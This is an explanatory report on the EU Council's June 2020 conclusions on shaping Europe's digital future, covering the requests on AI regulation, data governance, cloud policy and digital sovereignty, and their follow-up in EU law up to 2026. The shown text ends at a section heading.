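# The EU Council Conclusions of 9 June 2020 on Shaping Europe's Digital Future

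## What are the conclusions, and what force do they have?

The Council conclusions on shaping Europe's digital future are a political statement, not a law. The governments of the 27 EU member states approved them on 9 June 2020. The numbered paragraphs set out what the governments wanted from EU policy on data, artificial intelligence (AI), cybersecurity, 5G networks, digital health, online platforms and several other subjects. Readers return to the conclusions today mainly for six paragraphs on AI, in which the governments asked for concrete proposals ten months before the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was proposed. Those paragraphs record what every government could accept on AI at the time.

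The Council of the EU (the Council), made up of ministers from the member states, approved the June 2020 conclusions. It is easily confused with the European Council, a separate institution made up of the heads of state or government. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws, and the Council amends and adopts them, usually together with the European Parliament. The European Council sets the EU's general direction and, as the Egmont Institute (2022), a Brussels think tank, explains, has no legislative functions. It also issues conclusions, usually at the end of a summit and on broader themes. EU Neighbours' *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), a news item published the day after the approval, wrongly credited the European Council with the June text.

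### The Commission's digital package

The conclusions were the Council's reply to three papers that the Commission had published on 19 February 2020, known together as the digital package: a digital strategy, a data strategy and a White Paper on AI.

The conclusions take their title from the European Commission's digital strategy, *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020). The strategy is a five-year programme with three stated objectives: technology that works for people, a fair and competitive economy, and an open, democratic and sustainable society. Under each objective, the Commission listed its planned measures, most with a date. It promised a follow-up to the AI White Paper on safety, liability, fundamental rights and data in the last quarter of 2020, and planned to explore new rules for large online platforms in the same quarter. It also estimated that Europe was investing €65 billion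 a year too little in digital infrastructure and networks.

In the data strategy, the Commission planned a single European market for data, built partly on data spaces, which are shared arrangements for exchanging data within a sector such as health or energy. It announced a legal framework for data governance by the end of 2020 and a possible Data Act in 2021.

The third paper, the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), was a consultation document. Part of it dealt with promoting AI through research partnerships, public procurement and computing capacity. The rest dealt with regulation, starting from the position that existing EU law on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety already applied to AI. The Commission worried that this law might not work well. Opaque systems make breaches hard to detect and harder to prove. General product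 safety law covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own.

Some member states had meanwhile begun to propose or introduce their own measures. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended five levels of regulation, from no rules for harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. Denmark had launched the prototype of a data ethics seal, and Malta had a voluntary certification system for AI. The European Commission feared that the single market would fragment if each country took its own approach.

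The Commission proposed concentrating new obligations on high-risk AI, which a system would count as only if it met two conditions. First, the system had to operate in a sector where significant risks were to be expected, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The future law would list these sectors exhaustively. Second, the particular use within that sector had to be likely to create significant risks. The Commission gave the example of appointment scheduling in a hospital. Healthcare is a risky sector, but a fault in the scheduling software would not normally endanger anyone enough to justify legislation, so the software would not be classed as high-risk. The Commission also allowed for exceptions, where a system's purpose would make it high-risk in any sector. It named recruitment and other uses affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification,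 which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces.

For the high-risk class the White Paper contained proposed requirements on:

- the quality of training data;
- the keeping of records and data;
- information for users about what a system can and cannot do;
- robustness and accuracy;
- human oversight.

Remote biometric identification would face specific requirements on top of these. Authorities or designated bodies would check compliance before a system reached the market.

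The Commission suggested a voluntary label for everything outside the high-risk class. A supplier that chose to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set written for the label, could display a quality mark. Once a supplier had joined, it would have to comply. In June the ministers took up both the idea of regulating by risk and the label, but they did not repeat the two-part test.

### How the Council approved the text

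Croatia held the Presidency in the first half of 2020, so it chaired the Council's meetings and drafted its texts. On 1 April it sent the other governments a first version, the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Conclusions on Shaping Europe's Digital Future* (2020). National officials usually go through a draft together in a working party, but the pandemic had disrupted this, so Croatia asked for written comments by 20 April and hoped for a discussion in the telecommunications working party in May. Telecommunications ministers were due to adopt the result in Luxembourg on 5 June. The text grew from 36 paragraphs in the draft, some of them a single sentence, to more than fifty in the final version, many of them much longer.

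On 3 June, Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors that prepares the Council's decisions, discussed a Council of the EU draft dated 29 May. According to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2020), the ambassadors agreed on the text "as amended" and chose to have it approved by written procedure, in which governments reply by correspondence without having to meet.

Agence Europe's *Council of EU takes note of renewed mandate on Competence Centre* reported that the ministers' meeting on 5 June was an informal videoconference, so Croatia could not submit the conclusions for adoption. The Council of the EU's secretariat opened the written procedure the same day, asking governments to answer yes or no to the text by 17:00 Brussels time on 9 June. A government with reservations could attach a statement but could no longer change the text. The Council of the EU's *End of Written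 Procedure* (2020), a notice issued later that day, confirmed that the procedure had closed at 17:00 and that all delegations had agreed.

The correct date of the conclusions is 9 June 2020. The Council's later conclusions, *The Future of EU Digital Policy* (2024), wrongly give it as 5 June, probably because someone mistook the date of the ministers' meeting for the date of approval.

Every delegation agreed to the June conclusions, and a dispute a few months later shows that such agreement could not be taken for granted. Under the German Presidency in the second half of 2020, the governments negotiated another text, on fundamental rights and AI. One member state objected to the term "gender equality". Others wanted to keep it and, according to a Council of the EU note on the dispute, pointed out that the June conclusions already used it. The objection stood, and Germany issued the text in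 its own name. According to the Council's press release, *Artificial intelligence*, 26 delegations backed the text or did not object. Presidency conclusions of this kind express the position of the country holding the presidency, whereas the June text is the position of the Council as an institution.

### Whom do the conclusions bind?

The conclusions bind nobody in the ordinary legal sense. The Council of the EU's own guide, *Conclusions and resolutions of the Council*, explains that conclusions are not legally binding because the EU Treaties do not define them. Statewatch, an organisation that monitors civil liberties in Europe, classes them as "soft law". The Commission could have ignored the June text without breaking any rule, and a government that approved it remained free to oppose the bill that eventually followed. The German edition of the Official Journal published the text, the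 Council of the EU's *Schlussfolgerungen des Rates zur Gestaltung der digitalen Zukunft Europas* (2020), on 16 June in the C series, which is for information and notices, rather than the L series, which is for legislation.

An "invitation" to the Commission has limited force because the Council cannot table its own bill on AI, even if all 27 governments agree. Under Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU can adopt a legislative act only on a proposal from the Commission, unless the Treaties provide otherwise. This right of initiative lets the Commission decide whether there will be a bill, when it will appear and what its first version will contain.

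The Council can formally request studies and "any appropriate proposals" from the Commission under Article 241 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This takes a simple majority, which means at least 14 members according to the Council of the EU's *Simple majority*. The Commission may decline, but it must then tell the Council why, a duty that a political invitation does not create.

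The ministers did not use the formal route, Article 241, to request AI proposals. In the official French version, the Council of the EU's *Façonner l'avenir numérique de l'Europe* (2020), the preamble lists seventeen earlier documents and no Treaty article. Paragraph 23, in which the ministers asked for the proposals, does not cite Article 241, and the April draft does not mention it. They probably had little reason to use it. The Commission had already promised a follow-up to the White Paper within the year, and its consultation was still open, so requiring it to explain a refusal would have added little.

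According to the Council's guide, conclusions are not binding "but they can have legal effect", for example when they invite the Commission to present a legislative proposal. But the Commission may leave such an invitation unanswered, so the example is hard to understand unless the Council had requests under Article 241 in mind. Conclusions do have legal effects in some cases, the best known of which went to court.

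It concerned government deficits. In 2003 France and Germany were both running deficits above the EU's ceiling of 3% of national output, and the Council had already set each country a deadline for correcting its deficit. The Commission recommended stepping up the procedure, which can end in fines. On 25 November 2003 the ministers voted on those recommendations and failed to reach the required majority. They instead adopted conclusions, agreeing to suspend both procedures as long as the two countries kept to certain commitments, and to extend the deadline for getting below 3%. The Commission sued, and the Council argued that its conclusions were political texts without legal effects, so there was nothing for a court to annul.

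In *Commission v Council* (2004), Case C-27/04, the European Court of Justice rejected that defence. It held that anyone entitled to bring an action may challenge any measure of an EU institution that is "intended to have legal effects", whatever its name, nature or form. The Council's conclusions met that test because they made its power to take the next step depend on promises by France and Germany, and in reality changed its earlier recommendations. The court annulled the conclusions to that extent. One reason, according to its press summary, was that the Council could not modify those recommendations without a new move from the Commission, which held the right of initiative in the deficit procedure too.

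By that test, the AI paragraphs of June 2020 look safe from challenge because they contain nothing that a court could annul. The ministers suspended no procedure, altered no deadline and left the Commission as free as before to make proposals or not.

Much of the political signal in the conclusions comes from their verbs. By convention, each statement in Council conclusions opens with a verb in capitals. Some verbs express a view of what somebody else is doing, and the differences between them can be deliberate. The April draft used "SUPPORTS" for the Commission's plans for consistent cybersecurity rules but only "NOTES" for its plan for a joint cybersecurity unit, which would not have committed the governments to any opinion of the unit. "WELCOMES" is friendlier than "NOTES", though a government can welcome a consultation without endorsing everything in it. Other verbs are used to request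 action. "ENCOURAGES" is mild, while "INVITES" and "CALLS upon" are direct requests.

The difference in wording between the last two is weak evidence of a difference in force, because the conclusions exist in all the EU's official languages and the translators did not match the verbs consistently. For the request for AI proposals, the French version uses *invite*, while the German uses *fordert auf*, which is closer to "calls upon". In the next paragraph, where the ministers asked the Commission to evaluate an existing plan on AI, the French again uses *invite*, but the German uses *ersucht*, a polite request. The only verb in the paragraphs on data and AI that is plainly stronger in both languages is in paragraph 16, where the ministers urged the Commission to start discussions on fair access to data held by private companies.

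## What did the governments ask for on artificial intelligence?

The governments asked the Commission, in paragraph 23, for concrete proposals on AI and left it to judge whether these should include binding rules. Elsewhere in the AI section (paragraphs 19 to 24), they set out their hopes and worries about the technology.

### Benefits and risks

In paragraph 19 the ministers described AI as a fast-moving technology that could make the economy more innovative, efficient, sustainable and competitive. They expected it to benefit public safety, education, health care and the climate. They also backed rapid and innovative use of AI against COVID-19, without naming a particular use or attaching a condition. Elsewhere, they listed AI among the technologies essential to remote working, distance learning and research during the pandemic, and asked for privacy guarantees in contact-tracing apps.

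The pandemic also dominated the ministers' video meeting of 5 June. *Informellt videomöte med telekomministrarna 5 juni 2020* (Infrastrukturdepartementet, 2020), an annotated agenda from Sweden's infrastructure ministry, lists digital policy after COVID-19 as the first item and names AI among the technologies whose spread the ministers would discuss.

Paragraph 20 covers the risks of certain AI applications. The ministers' main concern was biased and opaque decisions, which could harm people's well-being, dignity or fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, gender equality, privacy, data protection and physical integrity, as well as their safety and security. They warned that such decisions could reinforce stereotypes and inequalities. Opacity makes bias harder to challenge, because a rejected job applicant has little chance of proving discrimination if nobody can see how a system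 ranked the candidates. The ministers also listed criminal and malicious misuse, such as disinformation.

Several governments cited paragraph 20 in the autumn dispute over the term "gender equality" in the German Presidency's text. According to the Council of the EU's *The Charter of Fundamental Rights in the context of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), only one government rejected the term, because neither the EU Treaties nor the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights uses the word "gender". The French version of paragraph 20 does not use the word either. The translators wrote *égalité entre les hommes et les femmes* (equality between men and women).

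### Safeguards and biometric data

In paragraph 21 the ministers agreed that the use of AI should be subject to appropriate safeguards wherever fundamental rights are at stake, but they did not define those safeguards. They asked for a careful assessment of the ethical, social and legal questions to make clear what new rules would cover and when they would apply. The new rules should address opportunities as well as risks, strengthen trust and promote innovation. This passage reads as if new rules were coming, although two paragraphs later the ministers asked for regulation only where necessary.

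In paragraph 22, the ministers made a general commitment to an ethical and human-centred policy and supported both halves of the White Paper. To promote AI, they wanted an EU-wide network of digital innovation hubs, which help businesses and public bodies take up digital technology. They also wanted to deal with the risks of certain uses while a system was still being developed and tested. This fits the White Paper's checks before market entry, which could include "audits of algorithms and data sets used in the development phase", according to Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020).

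The ministers asked for special attention to facial recognition and other biometric data. Taken literally, this wording is wider than the White Paper's category of remote biometric identification, because a fingerprint lock on a phone also uses biometric data. But the ministers asked only for attention, not for limits on police use of facial recognition or for the specific requirements the Commission had suggested.

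### The request for proposals

In paragraph 23, the governments first welcomed the public consultation on the White Paper and on the accompanying report on safety and liability. The consultation was due to close on 19 May, but the Commission extended it to 31 May and then to 14 June, five days after the governments made their request.

The governments invited the Commission to present "concrete proposals". In the April draft, Croatia had asked for "a concrete proposal". The plural left room for several measures, such as one on AI systems and another on liability, though the ministers did not say so. A proposal also need not be a bill, since the Commission can propose recommendations, which are not binding.

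The proposals had to take existing legislation into account. A government could read this requirement as a warning against duplicating the law on data protection or product safety, and in paragraph 4 the ministers had asked for all new digital rules to be compatible with existing law. It could equally read the requirement as a reason to legislate where existing law had gaps. The European Commission had reported in its White Paper that requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight were "not specifically covered under current legislation in many economic sectors".

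The ministers asked for a risk-based approach, meaning that duties should grow with the harm a use of AI could cause. They did not say how many levels of risk there should be or how to measure them. Both the White Paper's single high-risk class and the five levels that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended fit that description.

The EU Treaties already require EU measures to go no further than necessary to achieve their aims, so a disproportionate AI law would have been open to challenge even if the conclusions had not included the word "proportionate". The word was still politically useful to governments worried about the burden on small companies, because they could cite it later.

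The most important qualification in the paragraph is that regulation was to follow where necessary. The ministers did not say what would make a rule necessary, or who would have to show that it was. In practice, the Commission would judge this first, because it would draft any bill, and the governments could contest its judgement when the bill reached the Council.

The ministers included a voluntary label in the approach. The Commission's White Paper had proposed the label only for systems that were not high-risk, but the ministers set no such limit. Their wording therefore allows a label alongside binding rules or, for all but the most dangerous uses, instead of them.

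The ministers also asked that the proposals build trust and preserve safety and security while stimulating innovation and the use of AI. They did not say which aim should take priority if a safety requirement delayed a product.

### How could governments that disagreed both sign?

The paragraph leaves governments room to disagree about, for example, software that ranks job applicants. A government in favour of binding rules could point out that the ministers named discrimination as a risk in paragraph 20 and required safeguards in paragraph 21 where fundamental rights were at stake. It could argue that regulation is necessary because an employer who buys such software may be unable to tell whether it discriminates, so somebody has to test it before sale, and not all suppliers will do so voluntarily.

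A government that preferred voluntary measures could use the same text to argue that new regulation was unnecessary. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, and data protection law already applies to applicants' files. The proposals had to respect existing legislation and stimulate innovation. Better enforcement, plus a label to help employers find well-tested software, might be enough.

Both governments would be reading the paragraph correctly, but they would disagree about facts, such as how often the software discriminates and whether existing law already covers it, and about how much harm justifies a rule. By approving paragraph 23, they agreed to postpone that argument until the Commission had made a proposal. A government could no longer easily argue that the EU should do nothing about AI, or that every AI system should face the same obligations, because the wording excluded both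 positions, at least on paper.

### The coordinated plan

In part of paragraph 24, the ministers encouraged their own member states to keep up research and development, and the use of trustworthy AI, under the coordinated plan on AI. The Commission had published this plan in December 2018, after preparing it with the member states, Norway and Switzerland. The plan was a programme for investment and cooperation rather than a set of rules, and it was to be updated every year, according to the Council of the EU's *Conclusions on the Coordinated Plan* (2019).

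The ministers also invited the Commission to evaluate the plan once the White Paper consultation had ended. In the skills section of its April draft, Croatia had instead welcomed a revision of the plan that would focus on the skills needed to work in AI.

### What changed after the April draft?

The Council of the EU draft of 1 April had only two paragraphs on AI, numbered 11 and 12. They already included the request for a risk-based approach, which barely changed during ten weeks of negotiation. Most of the additions list concerns and other factors for the Commission to consider.

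| Subject | Draft of 1 April | Text of 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| Core request | "risk-based, proportionate and where necessary regulatory approach" | Same formula |
| Rights and equality | Well-being, data protection, physical safety and security; a general mention of "citizens' rights" | Adds dignity, non-discrimination, gender equality and privacy |
| Safeguards | "robust safety and security requirements" | Appropriate safeguards where fundamental rights are at stake |
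| Biometrics | Nothing | Special attention to facial recognition and other biometric data |
| Existing law | Nothing | The Commission must take it into account |
| Label | Nothing | A voluntary label forms part of the approach |

Of these changes, the longer list of rights, the safeguards and the words on biometrics strengthened the case for regulation, while the clause on existing law and the voluntary label favoured governments that wanted light regulation. In the AI section, the ministers replaced the reference to "robust safety and security requirements" with a statement that proposals should preserve safety and security. The final wording is weaker on this point because it no longer mentions requirements, which suppliers would have to meet.

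Support for using AI against COVID-19 was also new. The AI paragraphs in the 1 April draft did not mention the pandemic, although Croatia had asked elsewhere in that draft for an analysis of the lessons from COVID-19.

The pattern looks like a bargain in which both camps gained something, but comparing the two versions of the conclusions cannot prove that, because neither records who asked for what. Some additions may have been uncontroversial. The label and the concern about biometrics were both in the White Paper, so any government that had read it could have suggested them.

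### What was new compared with 2019?

The Council had adopted two earlier texts dealing with AI and had not asked for a new AI law in either. The conclusions of 18 February 2019 were entirely about AI, and most of their fifteen paragraphs covered investment, research, data and skills. The ministers encouraged every member state to have a national AI strategy or programme by mid-2019, and welcomed a plan to add AI modules to degrees in subjects such as law and psychology.

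In a single paragraph on legislation, the ministers said that EU law should be "fit for purpose" and should encourage companies to develop and apply AI across borders. They called for a review, where appropriate, of existing law on matters such as safety, privacy, liability and decisions made without human involvement. They also stressed accountability and fundamental rights. For ethics, they relied on guidelines that an independent expert group was writing for the Commission, which they hoped would give European industry a competitive advantage.

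Four months later the Council was, if anything, more cautious. Its *Conclusions on the Future of a highly digitised Europe beyond 2020*, adopted on 7 June 2019, called on the Commission only to "consider the evaluation of existing legislation", partly to create a reliable framework for human-centred AI. In *Ministers take stock of major post-2020 projects*, Agence Europe described the text as a middle way between governments that wanted more regulation and those that wanted less, and judged it vague enough to satisfy all of them. The 2020 wording served a similar purpose, but by then the governments were compromising over the content of future proposals.

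The April 2020 draft repeats the statement in the June 2019 conclusions that AI can contribute "to a more efficient and competitive economy". The ministers went on in 2019 to describe how AI could help with health care, food security and climate change, whereas Croatia followed the benefits in the 2020 draft with a sentence on biased decisions, threats to safety and criminal misuse. Neither 2019 text uses the word "risk" about AI or mentions facial recognition or a label.

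The governments had therefore moved in a year from asking whether existing laws still worked to asking for proposals that might include new laws. Regulation by risk, the label and the special treatment of biometric identification were new to the Council, but they all came from the White Paper that the Commission had published in February 2020.

### What did the governments leave open?

The conclusions do not define AI. The ministers wanted the scope of new rules to be clear, but that scope depends largely on the definition. A broad definition could cover ordinary statistical software, while a narrow one might cover only systems that learn from data. In June 2019 the Council had at least attached a footnote to the term, citing the expert group's ethics guidelines.

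The ministers also gave no list of high-risk uses and no method for drawing one up. None of the White Paper's five proposed requirements, from the quality of training data to human oversight, appears in paragraphs 19 to 24. The ministers did not say whether duties should fall on the company that builds a system or the organisation that uses it. They named no authority to enforce the rules and no penalties for breaking them.

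Much of this was reasonable at the time, because the consultation was still running and the governments would be able to amend any bill line by line once the Commission had proposed it. Fixing a definition in June 2020 would have settled a technical question before they had heard the evidence. But waiting also left the Commission free to meet the request in very different ways.

It is more striking that the ministers did not ask for any prohibitions, because people were already debating whether to ban some uses of facial recognition. The Commission had not proposed a ban in the White Paper either. In its own text in October 2020, the German Presidency noted the discussion about "possible bans" and whether such systems "should be used in principle", without taking a side. It also supported requirements for human oversight and transparency, and wanted supervisory authorities to have adequate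 capacity. Only one member state refused to agree to that text, so most governments were evidently willing to accept more detail than they had put into the June conclusions.

The ministers also gave the Commission no deadline for its AI proposals, although in paragraph 33 they asked for a package of measures on telecommunications networks by the end of 2021. The only date for AI was the one the Commission had set itself in its digital strategy.

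## What did they mean by digital sovereignty, and what did they want for data?

Digital sovereignty usually means Europe's ability to make its own choices and rules about digital technology. The ministers used the term in June 2020 without defining it. They applied it and similar terms to subjects as different as public health tools, cloud computing and microchips. They wanted Europe to depend less on foreign suppliers while staying open to them.

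### Sovereignty and openness in the conclusions

The main statement is in paragraph 5 of the Conclusions, where the ministers stressed that, after the pandemic, the EU should protect and strengthen its digital sovereignty and lead in strategic international value chains. A value chain is the series of steps that turns research and raw materials into a finished product or service. A country that controls an indispensable step has some power over everyone who needs the product. The ministers considered both aims essential to competitiveness, sustainable development and strategic autonomy (the EU's capacity to act without depending on others).

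In paragraph 8, on the pandemic, the ministers wanted the EU to have reliable digital tools and make autonomous technological choices so that it could better protect its citizens. In paragraph 9 they asked for particular attention to access to operating systems. This access mattered for contact-tracing apps, which relied on a phone's Bluetooth signal. The operating system controls that signal, and nearly all phones in Europe ran systems made by Apple or Google, so a government that wrote its own app could not decide alone how the app would work.

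In paragraph 17 the ministers described cloud services, which provide storage and computing power over the internet, as important for Europe's sovereignty. They wanted guaranteed protection for critical European data in the cloud, but did not say which data were critical.

Paragraphs 25 to 27 concern the technology itself. The ministers called supercomputing, quantum technology and cloud computing instruments of "technological sovereignty". They backed the continuation of EuroHPC, the joint European supercomputer programme, and wanted smaller companies to be able to use its machines. They also stressed the importance of microelectronics "made in Europe" for industries from cars to defence. So they cared where chips are made as well as who sets the rules, although they set no production target.

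The ministers also wanted the EU to remain open to countries outside it while people and companies in Europe keep control of their data (paragraph 11). In paragraph 17 they recognised a need to diversify, and therefore to cooperate with non-EU cloud providers that respect the EU's common values, human rights and fundamental freedoms.

A provider's nationality alone would therefore not disqualify it. But the ministers did not explain how a provider could prove that it respected EU values, or what should happen if its home country's law required it to hand over data stored in Europe. They were firmer about 5G networks, calling in paragraph 37 for restrictions, where appropriate, on high-risk suppliers of key equipment, while insisting on common, objective criteria for all suppliers.

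### What the ministers wanted for data

The ministers believed that Europe needed a critical mass of data to succeed in the data economy. In paragraph 12 they gave priority to pooling and sharing data among public authorities, companies and research institutes, provided this respected trade secrets and intellectual property.

In paragraph 13 they invited the Commission to present concrete proposals on data governance, meaning rules on who can share data, with whom and under what conditions. They also asked it to encourage common European data spaces and named nine fields:

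- health;
- the environment;
- public administration;
- manufacturing;
- agriculture;
- energy;
- mobility;
- financial services;
- skills.

The public and private sectors were to build these spaces together. The ministers also welcomed the Commission's plan to explore a general framework for data access, particularly one that made voluntary sharing cheaper, for example through common technical standards. They warned in paragraph 14 that wider access could cause problems, including poor or biased data, weak security and unfair contract terms.

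They were more cautious about data held by private companies. In paragraph 15 they supported the Commission's intention to explore how companies could share data with public authorities, but wanted the Commission to consider companies' legitimate interest in protecting sensitive know-how. In paragraph 16 they urged the Commission to start discussions on fair access to private data, including arrangements with fair, transparent, reasonable, proportionate and non-discriminatory conditions. Such conditions govern how a company shares its data but leave open whether it has to.

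In paragraph 17, the ministers called for a federation of secure European cloud services that member states could use voluntarily. A federation links separate providers so that customers can combine their services or move between them. The ministers thought it would be especially valuable to small companies, and said it would need fast connections, including undersea cables to islands and the EU's most remote regions.

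Paragraph 18 is about "vendor lock-in", where a customer stays with a provider because leaving would be too difficult or expensive. The ministers wanted cloud services in Europe to work with one another and to let customers take their data elsewhere, and they were open to new legislation if necessary. They also asked the Commission to speed up work on a "cloud rulebook", which would bring together the applicable rules and the industry's self-regulation.

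### What changed after the April draft?

In the Council of the EU draft of 1 April, Croatia had stressed the importance of "achieving technological sovereignty", which implies that Europe does not yet have it. The final wording refers instead to protecting and strengthening sovereignty, which implies that Europe already has some and is less dependent than the draft suggested.

The change from "technological" to "digital" is harder to interpret. The ministers kept "technological sovereignty" in paragraph 25, and Agence Europe's report on the approved text, *Member States support European approach for future*, also used the older term. The difference may have mattered little to the negotiators, although "digital" might seem broader because it can cover data and rules as well as equipment.

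The ministers extended the idea of sovereignty to new subjects, including cloud infrastructure. Croatia had linked cloud infrastructure to "digital agility, security and competitiveness", and the ministers added sovereignty and the protection of critical data. They also added the phrase "made in Europe", a commitment to openness towards third countries and a sentence on cooperation with non-EU cloud providers. The final text therefore sets out greater ambitions for Europe's own capacity while being more explicit about openness.

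The largest change on data concerned private companies. Croatia had encouraged the Commission to act "where necessary by way of data sharing obligations for companies", particularly in cases of "systemic market failure". The ministers replaced this with a call for discussions on fair arrangements. The Commission could therefore no longer cite the conclusions as support for obligations, though the ministers did not rule them out. They also cut Croatia's remark in the data section that "a few powerful players" dominated the data economy, but expressed a similar concern about large online platforms in paragraph 50.

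Croatia had also asked for data spaces that would serve "internal security and justice", but the ministers left them out. Their list of nine fields was not exhaustive, so the Commission could still propose a data space for police forces or courts, though the governments had not explicitly requested one. The EU's Counter-Terrorism Coordinator continued to argue for European data industries in internal security in a Council of the EU (2020) paper.

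Croatia had wanted a "single and coherent European approach" to cloud federation. The word "voluntary" in the final text left each government free to make other arrangements. Croatia had also supported the Commission's commitment to deliver the cloud rulebook by 2022. The ministers removed the date and asked for faster work, so the request sounded more urgent but was harder to enforce politically. As with the AI paragraphs, the motives behind these changes are unknown.

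### Did the term hide a disagreement?

Commentators were already arguing about the meaning of sovereignty when the ministers approved their text. Bauer and Erixon (2020), in *Europe's Quest for Technology Sovereignty*, wrote in May that the term's precise meaning "remains ambiguous". Writing for ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, they warned that a protectionist version of sovereignty would make it harder for many member states to obtain modern technology and attract foreign investment. They preferred a stronger single market in which technology companies could grow across borders.

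Two months later, Hobbs (2020) argued that the EU could not keep relying on its regulatory power in *Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, an essay collection from the European Council on Foreign Relations. The subtitle describes a move "from rulemaker to superpower". Burwell and Propp, writing for the US-based Atlantic Council, noted that many of the EU's initiatives could work against the strong position of American and Chinese companies in Europe.

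One can therefore object that the ministers agreed on the word "sovereignty" but disagreed about the policy. Suppose a health ministry needs a cloud provider for patient records. If sovereignty means building up European industry, the ministry should choose a European company, perhaps at a higher price, because the industry will not catch up without customers. If sovereignty means setting the rules of an open market, the ministry can accept the best offer from any company that meets European standards. Choosing the European company would give some protection against a foreign government or supplier cutting off the service. Data protection rules cannot provide that.

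The ministers did make a choice, because they wrote openness into paragraphs 11 and 17. This counters a reading of the conclusions as a call for a closed market, but it does not help the health ministry much. A government could welcome foreign providers in general and still reserve its most sensitive contracts for European ones, and the conclusions contain no guidance on where to draw the line.

### The data laws that followed

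The Commission proposed the Data Governance Act in November 2020, five months after the ministers asked for proposals on the subject. The law has applied since September 2023. It sets conditions for reusing sensitive data held by public bodies, and rules for intermediaries that help companies and individuals share data. It also created the European Data Innovation Board, which advises on common standards and data spaces. Companies can choose whether to use the intermediaries, which fits the ministers' preference for voluntary sharing.

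The Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, goes further. For example, a farmer who owns a connected tractor can require the company holding the tractor's data to share them with an independent repair firm. The company must generally do so on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, much like those in paragraph 16. Public authorities can also demand data from companies in cases of exceptional need, such as an emergency. The Council and the European Parliament thus adopted the kind of obligation that the ministers had removed from their 2020 conclusions. However, the duty to share a product's data arises from the user's request and does not require proof of a market failure, which Croatia's draft did.

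Data spaces have taken longer. In May 2024 the Council of the EU was still calling for the continued development of secure data spaces within and across sectors. The health data space received its own regulation in 2025.

The Data Act also covers part of what the ministers wanted for the cloud. It requires cloud providers to remove obstacles that prevent customers from switching to a competitor. In the cloud paragraph of their May 2024 conclusions, the ministers relied on the Data Act for interoperability and portability and did not mention the cloud rulebook. They did not mention the rulebook in their December 2025 conclusions on digital competitiveness either. A separate EU certification scheme for cloud cybersecurity was still unfinished in June 2026.

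The data laws may soon change again. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would repeal the Data Governance Act and move much of its content into the Data Act. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced that the governments had agreed a position on simplifying the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. Wade (2026), in *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom*, reported that 24 of the 27 governments supported it, and that campaigners feared it would give companies more freedom to train AI on personal data. The Parliament must also agree before any amendments become law.

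### Sovereignty policy after 2020

In their May 2024 conclusions, the ministers qualified the term, writing of "digital sovereignty in an open manner". They linked this to a fair, rules-based global market and cooperation with international partners. They also supported investment in European cloud services and welcomed a wider role for EuroHPC, which would invest in supercomputers suited to AI and make them available to start-ups.

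The ministers returned to the subject in the Council of the EU's *Conclusions on European Competitiveness in the Digital Decade*, approved in December 2025. They kept the phrase "in an open manner", but also suggested increasing the market share of EU suppliers, including through "the targeted use of public procurement where appropriate". That is a clearer commitment to European industry than anything in the 2020 paragraphs on data and the cloud. They asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services, partly because of foreign laws that apply beyond their own country's borders. They also emphasised the need for a common understanding of the basic principles of digital sovereignty, which suggests that they still lacked one after more than five years of using the term.

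The Commission's research centre has since defined digital sovereignty as the EU's capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain while remaining open and connected" to global networks, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The definition covers skills and rights, competitive markets, secure infrastructure and governance. It includes both sides of the old disagreement, so it offers limited help in choosing between them.

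The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* on 3 June 2026. According to the Commission, EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three companies from outside the EU control more than 70%. The Commission argues that the Data Act makes it easier to leave these companies but does little to create European alternatives.

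The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly to meet demand from AI. *Cloud and AI Development Act*, an official summary from the European Parliament, describes special zones where data centres would get permits more easily, and a common framework for public purchasing of cloud services.

The bill sets four levels of sovereignty assurance for cloud services, with stricter criteria at each higher level. Member states would assess which public services need which level, and auditors would check whether a cloud service qualifies. Companies from partner countries could compete if they met the required level. Only the highest level requires full EU control, and it would cover just 1% of public-sector data, in areas such as defence and national security, according to the Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026). The Commission has tried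 to specify where EU control is required, which the ministers did not do in 2020, in a way that would still let foreign companies compete for most public contracts.

The bill belongs to a wider package on technological sovereignty, which also includes a second Chips Act, a strategy on open-source software and a plan for digital technology and AI in the energy sector. The package's figures include €120 billion for semiconductors and €200 billion for data centres by 2036. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of the figures are targets for money the Commission hopes to mobilise.

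Reactions to the cloud bill divide along the same lines as in 2020. European Parliament Research found that several European organisations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue instead that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European alternatives grow, because it treats dependence on foreign providers as a problem of information security.

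In November 2026 the Council and the Parliament were still working on the bill. Ireland, which holds the Presidency until the end of 2026, was drafting the Council's position, and Wade accused Ireland of making it easier for large American companies to qualify as sovereign. Members of the Parliament wanted the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Europe's large telecoms operators welcomed the general direction of the Parliament's draft report, but Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans* reported that they were wary of extending mandatory sovereignty requirements to private companies that run critical services.

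## How did the requests on AI fare in the AI Act?

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 in response to the governments' request, and the Council and the European Parliament adopted it in 2024. The law follows a risk-based approach, as the governments had asked, but contains no voluntary label. It goes further than their request on biometric data. In the months before the proposal, several governments explained what they wanted from it, and their positions were harder to reconcile than the June 2020 conclusions suggest.

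### What did individual governments want?

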